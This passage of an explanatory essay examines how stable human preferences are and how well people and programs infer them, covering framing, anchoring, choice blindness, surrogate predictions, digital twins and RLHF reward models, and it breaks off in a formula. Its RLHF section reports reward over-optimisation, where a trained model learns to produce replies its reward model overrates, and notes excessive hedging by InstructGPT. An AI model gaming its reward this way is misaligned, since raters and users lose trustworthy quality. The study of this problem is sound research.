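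One objection is that "200 people will be saved" might mean "at least 200", so the two versions may not describe the same options. In *Exactly*, a post on the research blog Data Colada, Joe and Leif (2013) made the wording precise and still found the effect.

The effect does not appear every time. Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, tested a Covid-19 version on 1,000 Americans in autumn 2020 and found a gap of only about 5 points, which could easily be chance. His version described saving "200 of those 600 people", which may have made it easier to see that the options were equivalent. Wording still seems to matter when the subject is real to people, since most of the other replications from that year found a clear effect. In Gaines's survey, the gap was about 20 points among people who knew someone who had died of the disease, although that group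 was small.

### Arbitrary starting points

A person may rank things consistently and still have little idea what they are worth. For *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. They asked each student whether they would pay a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then asked for the most they would pay. Students could end up buying at prices based on their answers.

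Students with numbers in the top fifth offered $56 on average for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. But more than 95% of the students offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more for a highly rated wine than for an ordinary one. The arbitrary number raised or lowered their offers together without changing these rankings.

Anchoring's effect on prices has replicated less well than framing effects. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. Klein and colleagues found that anchors strongly affect guesses about facts, such as the height of Mount Everest, but this doesn't show how anchors affect what people will pay. An arbitrary number probably can influence a price, but the keyboard figures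 are a poor guide to the size of the effect.

### Defending a choice one didn't make

In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked 120 people which of two women's faces they found more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed participants the photograph they had picked and asked why they had chosen it. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the rejected photograph instead.

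People noticed no more than 26% of the swaps. In the other cases, they usually explained why they had chosen a face they had turned down. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had picked wasn't wearing any. The researchers called this choice blindness.

Choice blindness also occurs outside choices between strangers' photographs, which hardly matter to people. The same group later ran a tasting stall in a supermarket, where 180 shoppers sampled jams and teas. Shoppers noticed at most a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit. In a 2012 experiment on moral opinions, 69% of 160 people accepted at least one of two statements that the experimenters had secretly reversed. Much of this work comes from one group at Lund University in Sweden. Researchers at Maastricht University and elsewhere have also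 found choice blindness, but how often people notice the swap varies considerably between tasks.

Choice blindness is good evidence that people's explanations of their choices can be unreliable, which matters to anyone trying to learn what people want by asking why they chose something. It is weaker evidence that the choices themselves are unreliable. The man who mentioned the earrings may have really preferred the first face and then forgotten which one it was.

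### Do people's preferences really form loops?

The best-known evidence for loops in people's preferences comes from Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He used five gambles in which the prize fell by 25 cents each time the chance of winning rose by one twenty-fourth. When two gambles were next to each other in this series, people could barely see the difference in odds and often took the larger prize. When the gambles came from opposite ends, the difference was obvious and people often took the better odds. Their choices therefore tended to form a loop. Tversky had selected the eight participants from a group of 18 because they had shown signs of choosing this way.

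In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober re-examined Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies. They argued that a person's usual choices can form a loop even if the person never has circular preferences. Suppose the tenant cares most about rent on a third of days, quiet on another third and light on the rest. Her ranking is consistent each day, but over time she picks A over B two-thirds of the time, and does the same for B over C and C over A.

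They therefore used a different test. Any ranking without ties agrees with at most two of the judgements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". If a person always chooses by such a ranking, even one that changes, the frequencies of these three choices can't add up to more than 2. The changeable tenant scores exactly 2, while someone who always makes all three choices scores 3. The results of many studies designed to produce loops turned out to be consistent with transitive preferences.

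A person who changes rankings every day can pass this test, so passing shows only that circular preferences are not needed to explain the data, not that the person has one stable ranking. The psychologist Michael Birnbaum also objected that the test uses only overall frequencies and assumes that repeated choices are independent. Loomes and Pogrebna used a stricter test, which the changeable tenant's pattern would also fail, and only 13 of their 184 participants clearly failed it.

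### Consistency in spending

Economists also test whether people's choices under different budgets could come from a single utility function. In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv and colleagues gave more than 1,000 Dutch adults 25 budgets each to divide between two accounts. A computer then picked one account at random and paid out what was in it.

Suppose someone has 100 tokens, and each buys £1 in the red account or 50p in the blue one. She chooses £20 in red and £40 in blue. When the prices swap, she chooses £40 in red and £20 in blue. Each time, she could have had the other combination for 80 tokens, so her first choice implies that she prefers the first combination to the second, and her second choice implies the reverse. The contradiction disappears only if we ignore differences worth 20% of her budget, which gives her a consistency score of 0.8, where 1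 means no contradictions.

The Dutch participants scored 0.88 for consistency on average, much better than simulated people who chose at random. Those who scored higher also tended to be wealthier, even after the researchers allowed for differences such as income and education. This suggests that the score reflects something about people's decisions outside the experiment, although it doesn't show that consistency made them wealthier. A high score also doesn't prove that someone has thought about what she wants, because a person who puts every token into whichever account is cheaper will be perfectly consistent.

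### Asking again later

If people have lasting preferences, they should give similar answers to the same questions months apart. Researchers measure this by test–retest reliability, the correlation between the same people's answers on two occasions.

Random error in people's answers can make the correlation between two occasions low even when their preferences haven't changed. Suppose nobody's attitude to risk changes, and half of the variation between people's answers comes from lasting differences in how much they like risk and half from random error. The correlation between the two occasions will then be only 0.5. If each person answers four similar questions on each occasion and the researcher averages the answers, much of the error cancels out and the correlation rises to 0.8.

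*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity of risk preference measures* (Alexandra Bagaïni and colleagues, 2025) compared 358 measures of how much people like risk, using data from more than 500,000 people. People's reports of how willing they are to take risks and how often they do risky things, such as drinking heavily, were more stable over time than their choices in experimental gambles. Stable answers can come from a stable self-image as well as from stable preferences, so this result doesn't establish that asking people is better than watching them choose. People's scores on different measures were also only weakly related. Someone who invests boldly may drive carefully, so a single number for her attitude to risk might leave out most of what a helper needs to know.

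### Close calls and clear preferences

People's answers vary most when the options are nearly equal or the task is unfamiliar. Mosteller and Nogee's gambler gave mixed answers only for mid-sized prizes. In Loomes and Pogrebna's second experiment, people chose the safe bet over £4 92% of the time and over £11 14% of the time, but were almost evenly split at £8. Repeating a question can therefore help an observer tell a firm preference from a weak one. Someone who gives the same answer every time, and isn't just remembering it, probably has a clearer preference than someone whose answers are evenly split.

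An observer has to ask a question in different ways, as well as repeat it, to find out whether the way it is asked affects the answer, because people can be just as consistent when they set prices as when they choose. Experience with the subject does not always prevent reversals either. The casino patrons in Las Vegas showed them even though they had presumably gambled before. However, gamblers choose bets far more often than they set selling prices for them.

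Experiments also overrepresent unstable preferences, because experimenters look for cases where people might contradict themselves. Lichtenstein and Slovic, for example, matched their bets' average payouts so that neither was clearly better. Repeatedly asking people whether they would rather win or lose £50 would teach researchers little. The frequency of reversals in these experiments therefore does not show how often people contradict themselves when they order dinner or look for a flat.

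## How accurately people and programs infer what others want

The friend who guesses 70 of the tenant's 100 dinners correctly is invented, but the figure is realistic. Researchers have often measured how accurately people predict what treatment a patient would choose. In most US states, the law directs doctors to turn to a relative if the patient can no longer decide and has not named someone else to decide for them.

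### Relatives and patients

An unconscious patient can't confirm whether a relative has guessed their wishes correctly, so researchers put imaginary cases to patients who can still answer. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, quote a case in which a stroke has left the patient in a coma and on a breathing machine, with little hope of waking. Patients say whether they would want doctors to try to restart their heart if it stopped in that condition, and their relatives separately predict the answer.

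*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), by David Shalowitz and colleagues, pooled 16 studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the people who decide on patients' behalf. The surrogates correctly predicted which treatment the patients wanted 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patients did no better than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't improve accuracy.

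Other reviews report similar results. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports a median accuracy of 71% for surrogates. In two of the studies it covers, surrogates who had heard the patient discuss the subject were more accurate. According to *I Wish I Knew*, such discussions seem mainly to make surrogates less likely to say they don't know.

Even a high percentage can mean very little. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, 200 surrogates predicted whether a patient would want a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment:

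| | Patient wants the drug | Patient refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate predicts "wants" | 191 | 4 |
| Surrogate predicts "refuses" | 4 | 1 |

The surrogates were right 192 times, or 96%. But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who said "wants" every time would have been right 97.5% of the time. Statisticians allow for this with a measure called kappa. If the surrogates had said "wants" equally often but at random, they would have been right about 95.1% of the time. Kappa is their improvement over that figure divided by the largest possible improvement, (96 − 95.1) / (100 − 95.1), or about 0.18.

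### A rule that knows nothing about the patient

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler tested a rule of this kind, which a stranger could apply, on a wider range of cases. Surveys suggest that most Americans think permanently losing the ability to reason, remember and communicate is no better than death. The rule therefore predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering those abilities, and will refuse it otherwise.

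On the same cases, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%. Both figures are higher than 68%, probably because the cases the rule could handle were easier than average.

A few lines of code could apply this rule, so a very simple program can do as well as people who may have known the patient for decades. This is more because surrogates make mistakes than because the rule is insightful. They know things about the patient that the rule doesn't use, but they also introduce errors of their own. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that surrogates cannot entirely put their own wishes aside. Some of their errors may come from liking risk more or less than the patient does.

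The rule is not an equal substitute for a relative, even though the two score equally. In one survey that Shalowitz and colleagues cite, 75% of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. The rule is wrong about every patient who would want to be kept alive, and such patients are more common in some cultural and religious groups than in others. A daughter who knows that her father is one of them may be the only person who would predict his wishes correctly. A better version of the rule could account for characteristics such as age and religion, but it would still be wrong about people whose wishes are unusual for their group.

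### Partners, friends and jokes

Tastes are easier to test, because both people can say what they like. *Older but not wiser* (Scheibehenne, Todd and Mata, 2011) found that partners generally predicted each other's preferences better than chance. But people in longer relationships predicted less accurately and were more overconfident.

Science News' *Getting to not know you* reports that the study compared 38 couples aged 19 to 32 with 20 couples aged 62 to 78, and that the gap between the age groups was largest for food. The researchers checked whether the older people were less consistent in their own answers, but allowing for this widened the gap. Still, the older group was small, and it differed from the younger one in age and generation as well as in how long the couples had been together.

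When predicting each other's tastes, partners seem to rely partly on what people in general like. *Accuracy of food preference predictions in couples* (Scheibehenne, Mata and Richter, 2019) used a German survey of 2,854 people and found that partners predicted stereotypical tastes better than idiosyncratic ones, and likes better than dislikes. A person can also know a partner's general tastes but miss the exceptions. *An Information Theory Account of Preference Prediction Accuracy* gives the example of a man who doesn't like romantic comedies but likes *When Harry Met Sally*.

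Michael Yeomans, Anuj Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Making sense of recommendations*, found that a recommender system predicted which jokes people would find funny better than strangers, friends and family did, even though humans have a sense of humour and friends and family know the person. *It's No Joke* reports that the study used 33 jokes and 75 pairs of people, including spouses and close friends. The recommender and the human predictors probably had different information, since recommenders usually draw on ratings from many other people, which a spouse doesn't have. People were still reluctant to rely on the recommender.

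*Recommendation as Generalization* cites a 2008 study in which even strangers could predict the tastes of unusual users better than recommender systems could. A recommender that works by comparing people has little useful data when nobody else resembles the user.

### Working backwards from actions

A recommender can predict which joke will make someone laugh without any idea of why. Inverse planning is an older approach that tries to work out the reasons. A program first assumes a planner, which says how likely a person with given wants is to take each action. It then uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the actions to the wants:

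P(wants | actions) ∝ P(actions | wants) × P(wants)

The last term is the probability the program assigned to those wants before it received any data. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the program finishes by rescaling the results to add up to 100%.

A common choice is the Boltzmann-rational planner, which makes the probability of an action proportional to e^(αU), where U is the action's utility and α measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At α = 0 she chooses at random, and as α grows she gets closer to always choosing the best option. If α = 1 and a vegetarian café has 2.2 more utility for her than a donut shop, she is about nine times as likely to choose the café (e^2.2 ≈ 9), so she goes there about 90% of the time.

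Suppose the tenant walks past the donut shop on Monday and Tuesday and eats there both times. On Wednesday, she takes another route home because of roadworks, and she eats at the café. A program that considers only whether she prefers donuts or the café, and starts with a 50% probability for each, will now assign a 90% probability to donuts.

Now suppose the program also considers a third possibility, that she prefers the café but gives in to temptation on 90% of the evenings when she passes the donut shop. On other evenings she goes to the café 90% of the time. Even if the program starts out thinking this unlikely, its conclusion changes:

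| Explanation | Probability before | Probability of her three dinners | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers donuts | 45% | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 | 32% |
| Prefers the café | 45% | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009 | 4% |
| Prefers the café, but gives in when she passes the donut shop | 10% | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 | 64% |

The program now assigns a 68% probability that she prefers the café, although she ate donuts twice and went to the café once. The evidence hasn't changed, but the program now includes a planner it previously left out. It also relies on the normative assumption that giving in is a mistake rather than a sign that she likes donuts more when she can smell them.

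### The donut-shop experiments

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) presents a fuller version of this model. The person can have false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed noodle shop is open, and can be inconsistent over time, so not every mistake is treated as a random slip.

They modeled the inconsistency with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. With k = 1, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so a person would rather have $100 now. But $110 in 31 days is worth about $3.44 today and $100 in 30 days about $3.23, so she would rather wait for the $110. When the 30th day arrives, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

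A "naive" person does not foresee such changes of mind. In one of the paper's examples, Alice sets out for the vegetarian café by the shortest route, which passes a donut shop, and ends up eating donuts. Beth, who is "sophisticated", has similar preferences but knows she would give in, so she takes a longer route to the café. The program sees only the route and the meal. It uses these to estimate what the person wants, what she believes, how strongly she discounts the future, how random her choices are, and whether she is naive or sophisticated.

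The researchers then showed the same maps to people. In the first experiment, 120 people knew that the character was well informed and had gone to the café before. The participants judged temptation the most plausible explanation for Alice's route, and avoiding temptation the most plausible one for Beth's.

In the second experiment, 71 people each saw one route, without that background, and wrote their own explanations. The researchers sorted these into four main kinds, and the program agreed with people about which three were most likely. This is a modest success because, with four kinds, it required agreement only on which was least likely.

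In the third experiment, 50 people saw a character eat donuts twice and take the long way round to the café once. The program gave a 59% probability that the character preferred the café, and 54% of the people thought so. The figures are close, but the margin of error on the 54% was 7 points, so the group may have been evenly split. The figures also measure different things, since the first is the program's confidence and the second is the share of people who gave that answer.

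The people and the program had the same information, so the comparison was unusually fair. But the characters were drawings with no preferences of their own, so the experiments could test only whether the program interprets behaviour as people do. The researchers had also put temptation and false belief into the program by hand, so it could not have discovered a weakness that they had left out.

### Simulations of 1,052 people

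Language models learn about human weaknesses from text, so programmers no longer have to list them. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tested how well such a model can simulate a particular person. An AI voice interviewer asked 1,052 American adults about their lives and opinions, for about two hours each. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a widely used US questionnaire, took a personality test and played games for money.

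To predict an answer, the researchers gave a language model what they knew about the person and told it to imitate that person. They withheld the question they were testing, and dropped questions that overlapped substantially with the interview or with other survey questions. A 2026 revision of the study, which used the model Claude Opus 5.5, gives these results for the survey:

| Method of prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
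|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
| Most common answer among participants | 59.3% |
| Simulation given only demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Simulation given the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The participant's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographic facts such as age, race and politics added almost no accuracy beyond guessing the most common answer. The interview added a good deal, and most of that gain remained when the researchers removed 80% of the transcript.

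The study's original version became known for a score of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this was the simulations' accuracy divided by the accuracy with which participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later, not the share of answers the simulations got right. By the same calculation, the new score is 72.8 / 79.5, or about 92%. But always giving the most common answer would score 75% on this scale without distinguishing one person from another. The improvement over that strategy is more informative. In raw accuracy, the best simulation covers 13.5 of the 20.2 points between always giving the most common answer and the participants' own consistency, or about two-thirds.

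A good predictor can match a person's answers better than the person does, so participants' own consistency isn't a strict upper limit on accuracy either. Suppose someone answers "yes" to a question on 80% of days and "no" on the rest, at random. Her answers on two different days will match 68% of the time, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, but a friend who always predicts "yes" will be right 80% of the time.

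Some correct answers required no insight into what people want. The interview contained the answer to about one question in ten, and gave the model some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. In one of the paper's examples, the model can infer that a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work, which is sensible but has nothing to do with preferences.

The games come closer, because participants had to decide how much real money to keep, share or risk by trusting a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, simulations with the interview and survey were off by 0.29 on average. Those with only demographic facts were off by 0.27, and predicting the average choice for everyone would be off by 0.28. Participants' own choices differed from their earlier ones by only 0.21, so better predictions were possible, but two hours of conversation didn't improve the model's. The simulations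 chose more like people trying to maximise their earnings than the participants did. Park and colleagues suggest that an interview may reveal people's values without showing how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake.

### Digital twins on new questions

A digital twin is a language model that is given a lot of information about one person and answers as that person. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested twins of people who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and economic choices. The people and their twins answered the same questions in 19 further studies, many of them on unpublished material. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether people would share an article or apply for a job.

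The researchers scored each twin by how close its answer was to the person's. If a person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answered 6, the twin was off by one-sixth of the scale and scored 0.833. They also calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and people's answers, which shows whether the twins correctly predicted who would give higher answers.

| Information about the person | Average closeness | Average correlation |
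|---|---|---|
| None, and answers chosen at random | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None, but answers from the language model | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Most of the closeness came from the language model's general knowledge, and adding the 500 answers to the demographic facts improved it by almost nothing. The 500 answers helped more with the correlation. Suppose two people of similar background answer 2 and 4. Twins given only the background might both answer 3, while twins given the 500 answers as well might answer 3 and 5. Every twin is off by one point, but only the second pair shows which person gave the higher answer. The correlation was still weak, at 0.197.

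The twins also differed less from one another than the people they represented did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They tended to give perfect answers to factual questions that people often got wrong.

One comparison suggests why tests need new questions. People often stick with whatever option is already selected. The twins showed this tendency strongly in a well-known experiment but not in a newly designed one. They had probably learned the published result from their training text rather than how people behave.

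Detailed information helped surprisingly much in Park's study and surprisingly little in Peng's. A better language model may be part of the explanation, but Peng and colleagues also tried several newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and none did better overall than the older GPT-4.1. The difference in questions probably matters more. Someone who talks about their life for two hours will say a lot that bears on their religion, work and politics, which the General Social Survey asks about. Five hundred answers to personality tests and puzzles are less relevant to whether someone will share a particular article. The studies also score answers differently, so answering 3 instead of 4 is wrong in Park's study but nearly right in Peng's.

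If this is correct, a program that predicts someone's preferences well on one subject may do no better than a stranger on another. People have this problem too, as the couples in Basel did with food, but a friend can usually tell when a subject has never come up.

### Centaur and its critics

A model can learn from many people's choices instead of learning about one person in depth. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained a language model called Centaur on data from 160 psychological experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. They kept back 10% of the participants for testing.

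Centaur reads a description of an experiment and everything the participant has done so far, then assigns a probability to each possible next choice. The researchers averaged the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the participant's actual choice, so a lower score is better. Centaur scored 0.44, the same language model without the extra training scored 0.58, and specialised psychological models averaged 0.56. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of about 64%, 56% and 57% for the actual choice.

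Centaur also did better than the untrained language model on experiments that differed from those in its training data. In some, only the story had changed, with magic carpets in place of spaceships. Others added an option or came from a new field, such as logical reasoning. The comparison with specialised models is not entirely fair, because the researchers gave each specialised model one set of parameters for everybody, while Centaur may have picked up a participant's habits from the earlier choices it had read.

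Critics doubt that Centaur works the way people do. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) removed the instructions from the four tasks on which it had done best, leaving only the record of what happened. Centaur still predicted choices better than the specialised models. It did so again when they replaced the instructions with an order to choose the letter J every time. On two tasks, it also beat the specialised models when given only the participants' earlier choices. Its predictions were better with the original instructions, but it clearly used other clues too, perhaps including people's tendency to repeat or alternate their choices.

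This is a serious objection to the claim that Centaur understands the tasks, but a weaker one to the claim that it predicts well. If the tenant usually orders whatever she had last time, a friend can fairly use that habit to predict her next order. Centaur also didn't obviously fail when it disregarded the instruction to choose J, because a sensible observer who saw a record of the participant choosing other letters would conclude that the participant was not following that instruction.

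Other tests of Centaur are harder to dismiss. Critics found that it could recall far more digits than people can and respond with superhuman speed (Science, 2025). *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that the model behaves in "wildly implausible" ways under simple changes to an experiment, and that even good predictions would not explain human thought. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. A program doesn't have to think like a person to predict what a person will do, but odd behaviour under small changes is a reason not to trust it in situations unlike those in its tests.

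In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing four experts' ratings. Binz and colleagues used Centaur's predictions and another language model to find a short formula that weighs the number of good ratings against the reliability of the experts. The formula fitted people's choices as well as Centaur did and, unlike Centaur, shows what people were taking into account, at least in this simple case.

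### Compared with whom?

The claim that a program does "as well as people do" requires people who try the same task. Few of these studies had any:

| Program | Did people predict the same answers? | Does the score allow for people's own inconsistency? | Were the cases new to the program? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment rule (Shalowitz and colleagues) | Yes, surrogates of the patients | No | Partly: the rule came from other surveys on similar questions |
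| Interview simulations (Park and colleagues) | No | Yes, through a repeat two weeks later | Withheld questions from a familiar survey |
| Digital twins (Peng and colleagues) | No | Not in the main scores | Yes, in many of the studies |
| Centaur (Binz and colleagues) | No, only other models | Only in a separate analysis | New people, and some new tasks |

The simulations' 72.8% and the surrogates' 68% come from different tasks, so we can't conclude that the programs are better. The surrogates mostly faced yes-or-no questions about life and death, while the survey covered many subjects and often offered more than two answers. A fair test would give a stranger the interview transcript and have them predict the participant's answers to the same survey. The stranger might not do much better than the simulation, since even the participants repeated only 79.5% of their answers, but this is a guess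 without the test.

When programs and people were compared, on treatment choices and jokes, the programs were at least as accurate. This supports the computability argument's conclusion for predicting answers, and the programs did it without simulating anyone's brain. The comparison also shows how poorly people predict others' preferences, at least for treatment choices.

### Predicting answers and identifying wants

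Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A program that predicts the person will smoke again tomorrow will be right nearly every time. If it concludes that the person wants to go on smoking, its accurate predictions won't reveal the mistake, since behaviour alone can't show whether someone is doing what they want or making an error.

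Kleinberg and colleagues (2023) call situations like this "inversion problems", because the goal depends on a mental state that someone has to infer from behaviour. They imagine a smart pantry whose maker hopes its owner will enjoy it in the long run. If the pantry restocked whatever ran out fastest, it might keep supplying the biscuits its owner is trying to give up, even as its predictions of what she eats looked better every week.

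A good simulation of the smoker might predict both that she will smoke and that she will say she wishes she could stop. Someone would still have to decide which of the two to act on, and the scores for Park's simulations, Peng's twins and Centaur don't measure how well a program makes that judgement. The donut-shop experiments tested a similar judgement, but only against other observers' opinions.

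For *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, researchers asked 26 surrogates, people who had made decisions for patients, about a program that would predict the patient's choice. Twenty-one supported the idea, although a common view was that surrogates should still decide how to use the prediction. The other five would not use such a program, however accurate, because they had based their decisions on what was best for the patient rather than on what the patient would have chosen.

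For some patients, it isn't clear what the program should predict. In *Can surrogates really know patients' wishes?*, David Wendler, who worked on both of Shalowitz's papers, says that surrogates misjudge patients' preferences when the patient's mind changes radically, as in Alzheimer's disease. Patients themselves are unsure what they would want in that condition. A surrogate or a program can match the answer a healthy person gives about such a future, but neither can check that answer against what the person will want once they are ill.

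## What systems trained on human choices and ratings reveal

AI companies use people's judgements to test predictions and to decide how their models should behave. The usual method for shaping behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3, which continued whatever text it received, into InstructGPT, which was trained to follow instructions.

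To turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, OpenAI first had about 40 contractors write example replies for it to imitate. The contractors then ranked four to nine replies to each prompt, and OpenAI trained a second network, called a reward model, to predict their rankings. Finally, OpenAI had the language model answer new prompts and adjusted it to produce replies that the reward model scored higher. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's replies to GPT-3's 85% of the time, although nobody had given either model a definition of preference.

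### One score per reply

A reward model gives each reply a number, r. The Bradley–Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952, converts the gap between two numbers into the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B:

P(A ≻ B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.4, the gap is 1.1 and the predicted probability that the rater picks A is 75%. This is the Boltzmann-rational planner from the donut-shop example, applied to a choice between two options. Each comparison is scored with the same logarithmic penalty that Binz and colleagues used for Centaur. Here the penalty would be 0.29 if the rater picked A and 1.39 if she picked B. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average penalty over many thousands of comparisons. Adding 10 to every score would not change the gaps, so OpenAI set the zero at the average score of the contractors' own example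 replies.

The formula assumes that each reply has one score and that raters depart from the scores only through random noise. If raters prefer A to B three times in four, and B to C three times in four, the formula predicts that they will prefer A to C nine times in ten. The tenant who always picks flat A over B, B over C and C over A breaks this pattern. The scores that fit her choices best are all equal, so the model predicts even odds for every pair, as it would for someone with no preference.

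Reward models can also treat differences between people as noise. Suppose 60 out of 100 raters always prefer short replies and 40 always prefer long ones. A reward model without information about who is rating will score short replies about 0.4 higher than long ones, just as it would if every rater picked the short reply 60% of the time. A language model trained hard enough to maximize that score will then give everybody short replies.

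The formula also implies that a person's choice between two options doesn't depend on the other options. *Whose Preferences?*, from the Stanford course Machine Learning from Human Preferences, gives the counterexample of a reviewer who has already read two similar papers and is less interested in a third. The usual justification for giving preferences a single score is the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem. Nathan Lambert, who wrote a textbook on RLHF, says in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that practically none of the theorem's conditions hold in RLHF. But InstructGPT's 85% suggests that a model can be useful even if its assumptions are false.

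### What raters judge

OpenAI told the InstructGPT contractors to work out what the person who wrote each prompt wanted, and to skip prompts that were too unclear. The contractors were therefore mostly judging what would help a stranger rather than stating their own preferences, and the reward model learned from those judgments.

These instructions can determine which reply a contractor ranks higher. For harmful requests, OpenAI told contractors to prioritize helpfulness when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. A contractor could therefore rank the same two replies in opposite orders at the two stages without changing her opinion of either. InstructGPT also hedged too much, and OpenAI's researchers suspected that this was partly because they had told contractors to reward humility.

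Companies rarely publish such instructions, so, as Lambert points out, outsiders can't check whether a model's behaviour matches what its maker asked raters to look for. He also compares the forms raters fill in. Some let raters say that two replies are about the same, while an eight-point scale that Anthropic used for early versions of its model Claude forced them to favour one. Neither kind of form has an option for "I can't compare these", which is what the tenant would say about flat D.

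A model may also satisfy its raters without satisfying anyone else. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) calls it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same raters who trained it. Their approval shows the model has learned to please them, but their ratings may miss what matters. OpenAI later reduced this risk by also having contractors who had supplied no training data rate InstructGPT. They liked it about as much as the contractors who had supplied the data.

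### How often raters agree

Two raters who compare the same replies typically agree about 70% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The contractors who trained InstructGPT agreed on 73% of comparisons. Agreement was 72% among the people who compared summaries in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), and 67% in *HREF* (2024), which tested how well models follow instructions. Agreement also depends on what raters are judging. In *RMB* (2024), students agreed 70% of the time about which reply was more helpful and 86% of the time about which was less harmful.

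Some of the disagreement disappears when people discuss the comparisons. The researchers in the summary study agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. Discussion may have corrected misreadings, or it may have given the researchers opinions they didn't have before.

A reward model can predict the choices of people it wasn't trained on nearly as often as people agree with each other. OpenAI trained reward models on the choices of four-fifths of its contractors and tested them on the rest. The models predicted the new contractors' choices 69.6% of the time, while contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. The comparison is imperfect because the contractors were giving their own judgements, not trying to predict each other's.

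People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared replies to questions they had asked ChatGPT, so they were judging for themselves. Ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again three days later and favoured the same reply 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had originally called one reply much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

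Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for the same problem in two public datasets. In one, PRISM, people scored replies on a 100-point scale. When the same person scored two nearly identical exchanges, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases. One person gave the same friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

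Ghafouri and colleagues think the person who scored the greeting had no preference and filled in a number because the form required one. They think the person who scored the answer about Kanye West may have seen it as balanced on one day and evasive on another. That person's preference would then be constructed, like those in the psychology experiments. They accept that it can be reasonable to train on a constructed preference if someone favours one reply in 75% of contexts, but they see nothing to learn from the scores for the greeting.

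In the PluriHarms dataset, people scored how harmful requests were. When two requests meant the same thing, the same person's scores differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests, because the more consistent raters gave harm scores that were 13 points higher on average.

Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the results towards leniency. This may be partly an effect of the scale, since a rater who gives everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The reversals show that it matters whose ratings a company keeps, but not that the stricter verdicts are more accurate. Even perfectly consistent raters may be judging different things if one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting.

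### What happens when the score becomes the target

A reward model that predicts 70% of human choices can pick out better replies, but a language model trained to score well on it will also learn to produce replies that it overrates. The score then keeps rising while the quality of the replies stops improving or falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

Measuring this with people would require an enormous number of ratings. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of the people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and optimised against those. In the simplest version, a language model writes n replies and the small model picks its favourite. The true score of the winning reply followed the formula

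R = d(α − βd)

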